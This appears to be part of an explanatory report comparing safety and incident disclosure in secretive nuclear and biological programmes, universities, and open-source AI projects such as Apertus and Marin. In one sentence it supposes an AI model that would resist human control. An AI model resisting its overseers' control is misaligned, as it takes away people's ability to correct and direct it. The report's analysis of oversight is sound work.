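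## What do nuclear and biological weapons programmes show about safety under secrecy?

Military AI is too new and too secret to have a public accident record, but governments have declassified a good deal about older nuclear and biological programmes. In three well-documented cases, defence agencies came close to detonating a hydrogen bomb by accident, released anthrax over a city and shipped live anthrax by commercial courier. The US Navy's reactor programme is also military and secretive, yet it has an excellent reactor safety record. These four cases can help show whether secrecy caused the three failures, but because they are hand-picked, they can't show how often secret programmes have accidents.

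### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a US Air Force B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Crews of older bombers had kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives until they armed it, which almost ruled out an accidental nuclear blast. These bombs had a newer "sealed-pit" design, which kept the nuclear material inside at all times so that crews could use them faster. In 1958, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of such a bomb detonating by accident "approaches zero" with proper controls.

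According to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), cords pulled out both bombs' safety pins as the aircraft broke apart, and they began a sequence that normally required a human to start it. One landed almost intact, and an arming switch in the "safe" position kept it from exploding. The other fell without a working parachute, and the impact turned its switch to "armed". It didn't explode because its high-voltage battery had never started and the crash had damaged the switch's contacts.

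Experts from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, analysed the bombs within weeks, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also knew how close the accident had come to a nuclear explosion. The public knew about the crash but not these details. In a secret 1969 memo, Sandia's head of nuclear weapons safety wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). The memo became public in 2013 and Sandia's original analysis in 2014, 53 years after the crash.

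The switch worked as designed, so Goldsboro could be evidence of an effective defence and not just of luck. But the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents, and one working safeguard was a thin margin of safety for a bomb of several megatons.

Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up an existing programme to remove the cords. The larger risk came from flying armed bombers around the clock, which the Air Force continued to do for seven more years. It stopped after two more B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013).

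In the late 1960s, a safety review set the maximum acceptable risk of accidental detonation at one in a million per year for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. By the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts had found that they couldn't calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in a crash or fire. Senior officials decided that further studies and gradual improvements would be enough, because no weapon had ever detonated by accident.

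That was a weak argument, because even if the real risk had been 2% a year, or 20,000 times the limit, the chance of thirty years without a detonation would still have been about 55%. Sandia's experts objected to the decision and identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In early April 1979, staff at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and didn't replace it. The plant made anthrax for weapons. Its machines ran for several hours without the filter and blew spores over the neighbourhoods downwind. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026). The true toll is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet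 security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Workers had complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance before the release. Senior officers at the plant learned of the release, but city officials and the Defence Ministry in Moscow did not, so the concealment began inside the military, before the government had a public story to defend. Soviet officials later blamed contaminated meat, altered medical records and gave victims' families false death reports.

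The story misled at least one capable outside expert. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence of an accident, and he had doubts about it. In 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told the US Senate that the evidence supported it (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The Soviet authorities had refused to let independent investigators into the city, so Meselson relied partly on autopsy data that Soviet scientists chose to present. An outside reviewer of an AI developer could make the same mistake if the developer selected all the evidence.

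Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the accident in 1992, 13 years after it happened. He had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him too. Meselson's team then visited Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching downwind from the plant, and concluded that the plant was the source of the spores.

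The Soviet Union continued the programme after the accident. It moved production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, which protected the people of Sverdlovsk, but it also made a strain of anthrax three times as lethal.

Two facts weaken Sverdlovsk as evidence about defence agencies in general. The plant violated the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the accident would have meant admitting the violation. The Soviet government also concealed civilian accidents. In 1986, it said nothing publicly for two days about the explosion at the Chernobyl power plant. Its political system may therefore explain the Sverdlovsk cover-up just as well as military control does.

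### Dugway, 2015

A US Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied dead anthrax spores to other laboratories, which used them to develop defences against biological attack. Its staff irradiated each lot of spores, tested it for survivors and issued a "death certificate". On 22 May 2015, a private company told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that it had found live spores in a shipment.

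Dugway had produced 86 lots since 2004 and still had 33 of them. Seventeen of those 33 contained live spores, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Samples from the 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number of live shipments at 575. The true number may be higher, because nobody could retest the other 53 lots. If they contained live spores as often as the surviving lots did, about 27 of them were also live.

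Nobody fell ill, though 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax shipments* (2016). The Army concluded that the spore concentrations were low and the public was not at risk.

The investigation didn't find that Dugway's leaders knowingly sent out live anthrax, but they knew about other mishaps, which they blamed on outsiders or played down in reports to their superiors. Some staff had manipulated the documents used to certify that spores were dead. Inspectors visited every two or three years and missed these problems. They read written procedures and checked the laboratory's condition but didn't examine how it produced the spores. Staff also often cut back their work with dangerous pathogens before announced visits.

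Disclosure was much faster than at Goldsboro or Sverdlovsk. In July 2015, the Pentagon published a review, and the deputy defense secretary called the shipments "a massive institutional failure", as U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015) reported. Only 86 recipients were known at that point, less than half the final count. In August, the CDC suspended Dugway's permission to handle dangerous pathogens. The Army's investigators recommended that the Army consider holding 12 people accountable, and GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found progress on the investigation's 35 recommendations.

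The error was discovered because Dugway's customers were outside the Army and could test the spores they received. A laboratory that did not share its spores might never have discovered a similar error.

Military control doesn't explain the error very well either. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) reports that in June 2014 the CDC, a civilian health agency, exposed 75 of its staff to anthrax after using an inactivation method that nobody had validated for that bacterium. The Army also lacked a validated method. Its investigators couldn't say whether better management would have prevented the shipments, because there was so little research on how anthrax spores survive radiation.

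### The US Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint programme of the Navy and the Department of Energy, began in 1948 and is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. By 2003 it had put reactors in 210 ships and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident, according to NASA (2003), which studied the programme for lessons it could apply to human spaceflight. Most of the programme's technical requirements are classified.

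Military reactors are not inherently safe. In 1961, a US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three operators, and a reactor accident on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed several of its crew. Naval Reactors uses the Army accident in its training.

#### What explains the record?

NASA credited several features of the organisation. Naval Reactors sets the technical requirements for every reactor and checks that ships and shipyards meet them. This authority is separate from the command of the fleet, so a ship's captain runs the reactor but doesn't write the rules for it. The programme's director has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. Its main contractors receive a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they have less reason to rush.

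The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US military. Hyman Rickover, the founder, stayed for 34. Someone who expects to be in charge for that long can't easily leave a problem for a successor. Engineers also must treat their technical decisions as their own responsibility for the rest of their careers. Rickover argued that if nobody can name the person responsible for a failure, "you have never had anyone really responsible".

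The director personally interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor, and crews train for more than a year before they qualify. Later training also covers other organisations' disasters. By May 2003, the programme had held 143 sessions of a seminar on the loss of NASA's space shuttle Challenger.

Naval Reactors also has procedures for handling disagreement and reporting problems. If two engineers can't agree on a proposed change, the one who objects writes a dissent and the director hears both sides. Ships must report any departure from normal operation, and the programme shares the reports so that other crews can learn from them. By 1991 it had received about 12,000 such reports from its nine land-based training reactors alone, many about things like blown fuses and loose wires. At Dugway, by contrast, leaders played down mishaps even to their own headquarters.

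These features resemble those that high-reliability theory recommends, but NASA's study can't show which of them mattered. Much of the safety may come from the engineering. Naval reactors partly regulate themselves and give operators plenty of time to respond to a fault, so the system is more loosely coupled than Perrow's theory of accidents would suggest.

NASA, a civilian agency that works largely in public, had lost two space shuttles and their crews by the time it finished this study of a secretive military programme. Spaceflight Now reported that the board that investigated the second loss, of Columbia in 2003, wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers.

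#### How good is the evidence?

GAO (1980) examined 17 safety and health allegations made by two former instructors at a Navy training reactor in Connecticut, including leaking valves and exposure to asbestos dust. Later allegations about another site led to a much broader audit by GAO (1991). The auditors reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports, took their own air samples and wrote to over 4,000 workers to ask for complaints. They found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel, and no evidence that anyone had received more radiation than the federal limit.

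The same audit found that the programme had historically been exempt from most outside oversight and had wrongly classified some documents. It found no pattern of the programme using classification to hide problems, but concluded that secrecy had contributed to public mistrust. Past work had left pollution that needed continuous monitoring.

The evidence has gaps. GAO looked at laboratories and land-based reactors, not ships at sea, and a Naval Reactors official helped to verify NASA's account. The record also covers only reactor safety, so it doesn't reflect the Navy's loss of the nuclear submarines Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with everyone aboard. But a serious release of radiation would have been hard to hide in the foreign ports that these ships visit, so the record is probably much more reliable than a lack of reported accidents at a closed weapons site.

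### The Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons sites

Naval Reactors largely oversees itself, because the same director is responsible for building reactors and for their safety. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, had a similar conflict of interest on a larger scale. It made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power, so a strict safety rule could slow the growth of an industry it was supposed to encourage.

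Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave civilian regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the weapons sites to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Commercial power plants now had a regulator that didn't promote them, but at the weapons sites the department that had to meet production targets was still the main judge of safety.

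The sites had a poor safety and environmental record. GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (1986) examined nine of them and found that groundwater at eight contained radioactive or hazardous substances above proposed standards. In testimony to the Senate, GAO said that more than 20 of its reports had described unresolved safety and environmental problems across the weapons complex. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to provide an outside check. The board can make recommendations but can't fine or license a site. In *Nuclear Safety* (1991), GAO still raised concerns about safety culture at Savannah River in South Carolina, where the department was trying to restart three reactors.

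Naval Reactors was part of the same department, did secret work during the Cold War and also judged much of its own safety. GAO (1991), which had testified many times about problems elsewhere in the department, nevertheless told Congress that Naval Reactors was "a positive program in DOE". The use of private contractors doesn't explain the difference either, because General Electric ran both a laboratory for Naval Reactors and, until the mid-1960s, the Hanford plutonium site in Washington state, one of the most contaminated places in the country.

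This is a large difference within one type of institution, and it shows that self-oversight doesn't always lead to poor safety. Naval Reactors may have avoided poor safety because its leaders were unusually demanding, which is hard to guarantee elsewhere. It also had some outside review, since the NRC and its advisory committee read the classified safety analyses for new reactor designs. Classification makes external review harder, but a government can give independent experts the clearance to do it.

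### What secrecy does to learning

An organisation can learn from accidents it never makes public, as long as the people who could prevent the next one hear about them. Naval Reactors makes sure they do. The nuclear weapons programme was less consistent. A 1959 Sandia study had to collect accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it, and recommended that the Defense Department tell the AEC about every accident. The AEC's laboratories designed the bombs, and had been working without a full record of how they failed.

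Secrecy also removes pressure from outsiders. The 1959 study warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could provoke public and diplomatic reactions leading to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". After Goldsboro, engineers knew how close the bomb had come to exploding, but the alert flights continued. They ended after crashes in Spain and Greenland contaminated allied territory, caused a diplomatic uproar and required large clean-ups. Missiles had made bombers less important by then, so publicity may not have been decisive. But if Americans had known the full story of Goldsboro in 1961, the Air Force would at least have had to defend the flights.

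Other institutions can't learn from an accident they never hear about, and companies and civilian agencies also keep accidents quiet. In 1955, a polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a US company, contained live virus and paralysed 164 people. Dhawan and colleagues note that a vaccine from another company, Wyeth, caused 37 polio cases, and that the report on them stayed confidential. In their review of seven well-studied laboratory outbreaks, most of which had no military connection, delays in government action and public communication recurred.

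Fear of punishment can keep people from reporting accidents even where nothing is classified. After several mishaps at US laboratories in 2014, expert committees proposed a no-blame system for reporting incidents with dangerous pathogens, similar to one that pilots use. Haines and Gronvall found that nobody had created it by 2022.

### Does the comparison carry over to AI?

A bomb can destroy only one place, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. But a thief who copies an AI model's weights can run the model anywhere, and the developer can't recall the copy. Keeping weights secret therefore does more for public safety than most of the secrecy around the Goldsboro accident did.

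Secrecy about incidents, however, may do more harm in AI, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If ten agencies use one model and the first to discover a dangerous fault classifies it, the other nine remain exposed. A defence agency could protect the weights and still share incident reports with the developer and other users, much as Naval Reactors shares reports among its crews.

The Navy's approach would be hard to copy for other reasons too. Naval Reactors controls its reactors from design to disposal, while the Pentagon buys its AI models from companies. The Navy's rules reflect decades of experience with reactors that change slowly, but developers replace AI models within months. Engineers can also calculate how a reactor will behave in most emergencies. AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would resist human control, so their position is closer to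 that of the Sandia experts who couldn't calculate how unsafe a bomb was.

Wartime urgency makes it harder to judge the effect of military control. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air because it feared a surprise Soviet attack, and a civilian agency with the same job might have taken the same risks. No company or university has ever had a nuclear arsenal, so we can't compare the Air Force with one. A company that believed it was in a race to build AGI might feel similar urgency.

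But urgency can't be the whole explanation, since Naval Reactors worked under the same Soviet threat. Its record was probably better partly because safety helped it do its job. A submarine with a failed reactor is useless, and its crew lives beside the reactor for months. Safety devices on a bomb, by contrast, could interfere with using it. In 1959, the general in charge of the bombers wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety and a quick, reliable weapon.

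Military AI has hazards of both kinds. A model that often misidentifies targets is a bad weapon, so a defence agency has its own reason to fix that. It has much less reason to keep a precaution that makes a model slower or more likely to refuse an order, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to notice if the agency removed one.

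## Are universities and public research institutes more careful?

Universities reward publication and have no investors waiting for a launch, so they should be more open and less rushed than companies or weapons programmes. They build too few large AI models to test this well, but their chemical and biological laboratories have a longer safety record.

### What academic and public institutes build

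The best-known recent academic model is Apertus, a family of open-weight language models from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It first appeared in September 2025, and version 1.5, which also accepts images and audio, followed in July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, explains that the project began because Switzerland had a new publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 specialised chips. The developers also wanted Switzerland to control its own AI, and to show that they could build a model while respecting the rights of people who own its training data.

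Apertus is well behind the frontier. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, while leading Chinese open-weight models have had several hundred billion since 2024. *Open weights, open data, open science*, the Swiss AI Initiative's website for the project, describes Apertus as competitive with the best open models of the same size. After a year, people had downloaded it more than four million times, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

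Apertus's size also affects which legal rules apply to it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer of such a model to test for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The larger original Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so this model needed roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If academic developers report fewer incidents than companies do, the smaller size of their models may be part of the reason.

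The Swiss AI Initiative has published the training data, code, weights and alignment principles, and describes how it removed personal information and honored website owners' requests to exclude their text. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, is similarly open about its OLMo models. This fits the earlier finding that only two models in one openness index earned points for disclosing pre-training data, and both came from research institutes.

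Despite this openness, Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, as Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. Open data should help outsiders find the cause.

Its developers also knew little about what happened to the model after release. In September 2026, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant, which gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time (Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). For a year before that, they had no direct way of hearing about incidents, so they would have struggled to disclose them.

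None of this is reckless, because a model that trails the frontier probably gives an attacker little that better models don't already offer, and so needs less testing for catastrophic risks. But because their models trail the frontier, no university has had to decide whether to hold back one of the world's most capable models, which would be a much harder test of its caution.

### What university ethics boards review

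University ethics boards, which US universities call institutional review boards, exist to protect people who take part in research, so they may be less of a check on AI safety than they seem. Under US federal rules, they review studies in which researchers interact with living people, intervene in their lives or use identifiable private information about them. The boards check that participants have given proper consent and that the risks to them are reasonable.

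A researcher who pays volunteers to talk to a chatbot and measures whether it changes their political opinions needs a review board's approval. Training the chatbot on public web text generally doesn't require approval, because the researcher doesn't interact with the people who wrote the text or use private information about them. Under the federal rules, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so a board that did review a new model would have no mandate to ask whether criminals could misuse it.

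Stanford University requires applicants for some AI grants to describe the risks their work poses to society and discuss them with a panel before they receive the money. But this review happens before the research starts, and many of a model's dangers become apparent only after training.

Ethics boards are also closer to self-oversight than external review. The university appoints the members, and US rules require only one of them to have no other connection to it.

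### What 1,178 safety papers can show

Universities publish a great deal about AI safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for terms such as "language model" in titles and abstracts, and added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, of which 795 came from universities and 383 from companies.

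Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution a share of the credit based on its number of authors. By this count, safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Universities and companies differ more in the topics they study than in how many papers they publish. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics now do almost all of the work on ethics and bias. After the adjustment for authorship, universities had 53 papers that mentioned misinformation or related abuses such as phishing, and companies had 8, although universities published only 2.3 times as many papers overall. Universities had 28 papers on factual and coding errors and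 companies had 24, so companies gave that subject a larger share of their attention, perhaps because such errors put customers off.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to commercial incentives. They also point out that companies rarely share their records of how people use deployed models. Academics may therefore study some problems less than they would like.

These counts are weak evidence of how carefully anyone builds AI. The study excluded system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of particular models. Those are closer to a record of precautions than most research papers are. Academics also often study models that somebody else built. A university that published a hundred papers on bias would have the same count whether or not it tested its own model before releasing it.

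A company can also do safety research without publishing it. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons. The citation totals can also depend heavily on a single paper. The data appear to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and all the company's other papers have 17,709 combined.

### The infection at Texas A&M

Pathogen research shows more directly how universities handle danger. US laboratories need federal permission to work with "select agents", a set of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and must report certain accidents to the CDC.

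In February 2006, a worker in a biodefence laboratory at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long, feverish illness, while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne germs. The university didn't promptly report the infection. Two months later, it also failed to report that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Both incidents became public after the Sunshine Project, a nonprofit that monitored biodefence research, found them in documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

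The university told the CDC about the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, a year after confirming the illness, according to the Sunshine Project's account in CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. On 30 June the CDC stopped all of the university's work with select agents, the broadest such order it had issued. It sent 18 investigators, who found experiments the CDC had never approved, three missing vials and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents. University officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That might explain why they didn't report the Q fever exposures, but the *Brucella* infection was a confirmed illness.

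In 2008, Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest penalty to that date for breaking the rules on select agents. The regulations allowed $500,000 per violation and officials counted more than a dozen, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, so the penalty could have exceeded $6 million. The allegations listed in *Select Agents and Toxins*, a record kept by the US health department's inspector general, include a failure to make sure that the university fixed problems found in annual inspections.

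The incidents became public partly because Texas A&M is a state university and must answer public records requests. A private university or a company could usually have refused. The disclosure seems to have resulted from public ownership rather than an academic culture of openness.

### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a plastic syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites on contact with air. The plunger came out and her sweater caught fire. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns about three weeks later.

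California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, found that Sangji had never received adequate training. UCLA's safety officials considered missing protective equipment "part of the culture", according to the National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), and they had no power to punish anyone for it. In the 14 months before the fire, UCLA had also failed to tell the state about two similar accidents that injured students, as Ménard and Trant (2020) note in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*.

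Cal/OSHA fined the university nearly $32,000, according to Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs*. Prosecutors later brought felony charges against the university's governing body and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory. The university settled in 2012 by accepting stricter safety rules and up to three unannounced inspections a year until 2016. Harran avoided a trial in 2014 by agreeing to pay $10,000 and do 800 hours of community service. Ménard and Trant knew of no professor anywhere who had been dismissed or denied funding over a poor safety record.

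UCLA began inspecting its chemistry laboratories rigorously in 2009 and made staff report every accident. Slides in Merlic (2018), *Analyzing academic laboratory accidents*, show that incidents in the chemistry department rose in 2010 and 2011 and fell from 2012. The rise probably reflects better reporting, much as Anthropic's count of incidents grew when its staff searched more transcripts.

### Are academic laboratories really 11 times as dangerous?

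Chemists have often repeated the claim that researchers are 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. The figure comes from a 2013 letter to the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* by executives at Dow Chemical, Corning and DuPont.

The letter's statistic was the injury rate for whole universities, including dining halls and groundskeeping, divided by the rate for the whole of Dow, so it didn't compare laboratories. In 2016 the magazine added a note calling the statistic inaccurate, and *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016) reproduced the note. Kemsley (2016), an editor at the magazine who had questioned the statistic from the start, discussed it on a chemical safety mailing list in a thread called *Source of the OSHA statement*.

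In the same thread, Backus (2016) traced similar, earlier claims to James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute, who had surveyed a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. A 1995 handbook put the academic accident rate at 10 to 50 times the industrial rate. Kaufman later said 10 to 100 times, and a 2009 Slate article put it at "hundreds" of times. Kaufman told colleagues that the number was an estimate and didn't come from any single set of data.

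The table shows some of the available rates. The national figures for 2014 come from a university safety engineer's check, which Wood-Black (2016) quotes in that thread. The figures for UCLA and California come from Merlic.

| Group | Injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year |
|---|---|
| UCLA laboratories | 1.5 |
| UCLA as a whole | 3.0 |
| Colleges and universities in California | 2.9 |
| Chemical manufacturing in California | 2.8 |
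| US chemical manufacturing, 2014 | 2.3 |
| US private and state educational services, 2014 | 2.1 |
| Dow Chemical | About 0.2 |

UCLA's laboratories have about half the injury rate of the state's chemical manufacturers, but roughly eight times Dow's. Dow told Kemsley that its research laboratories were about as safe as the rest of the company, so the letter may have been roughly right about Dow. But the average US chemical manufacturer also had more than ten times Dow's injury rate. The famous number therefore reflects how low Dow's injury rate is for a company at least as much as any difference between companies and universities.

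These rates could also make universities look safer than they are. They often leave out students who aren't employees, and some states exempt public universities from reporting, according to Undark's *Warning* (2016). Ménard and Trant found no comprehensive count of academic laboratory accidents anywhere, and called the state of the research "unconscionable". In the studies they reviewed, 25% to 38% of laboratory staff had been involved in an accident or injury that their supervisor never heard about.

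A single university's accident count isn't much use either. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* points out that academic experiments are small and intermittent, so some institutions may never have a serious accident. Those institutions then have little reason to review their safety practices. For pathogen laboratories, at least, one set of inspectors applies the same rules to universities, companies and government bodies, which allows a fairer comparison than accident counts do.

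### Which practices benefit from academic freedom?

Defenders of academic AI can point to open publication, reproducibility, and freedom from commercial pressure. Open publication does reduce secrecy. For example, anyone can inspect the data behind Apertus, but not the data behind most companies' models.

But researchers who publish their methods don't always disclose the hazards. Only 8% of the 726 chemistry journals in one study required authors to mention safety. The same study searched published articles for 11 dangerous compounds, including the one that killed Sangji, and found 107 mentions but only one article with a warning. AI researchers could similarly publish everything needed to reproduce a model without reporting what went wrong during training.

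Universities and public research institutes have a partial advantage in external review. Independent scientists can examine an open model without asking permission, which is better than a company choosing its reviewers. But repeating the whole training run takes a supercomputer, and replication checks whether a result is correct, not whether the people who produced it worked safely. Government agencies checked safety at both Texas A&M and UCLA.

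The argument that universities are more careful fails for incident disclosure, since both universities kept quiet about accidents they should have reported. A third example suggests that the problem is sometimes poor record-keeping rather than concealment. In 2010, a student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated, and federal investigators found that the university had no system for recording accidents and near misses.

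Academia's freedom from commercial pressure matters less for safety investment than it might seem, because academics have their own deadlines. "Time is thesis", one student told the National Research Council, meaning that students who produce results faster can graduate sooner. The council also found that working out who is responsible for safety is often much harder in a university than in industry.

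In a survey by Schröder and colleagues, described by Ménard and Trant, 18% of academic researchers assessed the risks of their work, compared with 43% in industry and 36% in government. Academics were also the least likely to wear lab coats or eye protection. People tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, but that could explain a gap this large only if academics were unusually honest. Surveys of AGI projects also gave no sign that academics invest more in safety, since slightly fewer academic than corporate projects were engaged with it.

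## Do open-source collectives make up in openness what they lack in control?

An open-source collective may lack the employer, funder and safety office that a university laboratory has, and its supporters expect public scrutiny to replace management. The theories predicted that collectives would keep very few secrets and spend very little on safety.

Companies build most open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that a widely used definition of open-source AI requires. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face and Marin as groups that release their training data and code as well as their weights. Hugging Face is a company and the Allen Institute is a research institute, so a fully open model doesn't have to come from a collective.

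### How collectives organise and pay for their work

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. People joined whichever projects interested them. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied computing power. The group released its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. In 2023, EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute with paid staff, which makes it more like an academic body.

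BigScience was larger and more formal. In 2021 and 2022, more than 1,000 researchers split into working groups on subjects such as data, ethics and evaluation, with Hugging Face coordinating. France gave them time on a public supercomputer. Their model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Its licence banned certain harmful uses, but BigScience couldn't see what people did with the copies they downloaded. As a one-year project, it also had no permanent staff to deal with later problems.

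Newer groups pool computing power over the internet. Chips in a data centre exchange updates constantly while they train a model, and home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over ordinary connections would take 5,000 years. To avoid this, participants in decentralised training each work alone for a while and then share a compressed summary of the changes. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants took 30 training steps between exchanges and compressed their updates more than 146-fold.

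| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Anyone with at least eight advanced Nvidia chips |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

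These models are far from the frontier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67%, about the same as a similarly sized model Meta released in 2023. Consilience scored 24%, about the score expected from random guessing, although Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents that run mainly as proof that the method works. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days.

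By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models, according to Epoch AI. Their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these groups can gather enough chips this decade.

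All four organisers in the table are companies, and outsiders who contribute computing power don't get much say over what those companies build. Covenant AI made a similar complaint about Bittensor, the blockchain network where it ran its project, which rewards contributors with its own cryptocurrency. Covenant left in April 2026, alleging that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still had control of the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Steeves disputed some of Covenant's accusations but did not address this one, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

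Marin is the closest thing to a collective that trains very large models. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and it develops its models in public on GitHub and Discord. A nonprofit, Open Athena, now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. According to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026), a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power for Marin's latest model.

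Marin finished the main stage of training that model on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, and Marin trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Applied to those 23 billion parameters, the rule of thumb from the Apertus estimate gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is five times as many as Covenant-72B needed, but a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

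### Who inspects an open project?

Marin keeps very little secret. It publishes its data recipe, code and weights, including checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Before a big run, it registers a public forecast of the result, and anyone can watch the training live. Dial also describes small faults that the team found beforehand, of a kind that companies seldom disclose. One was a calculation error that corrupted part of the model in about one in ten runs.

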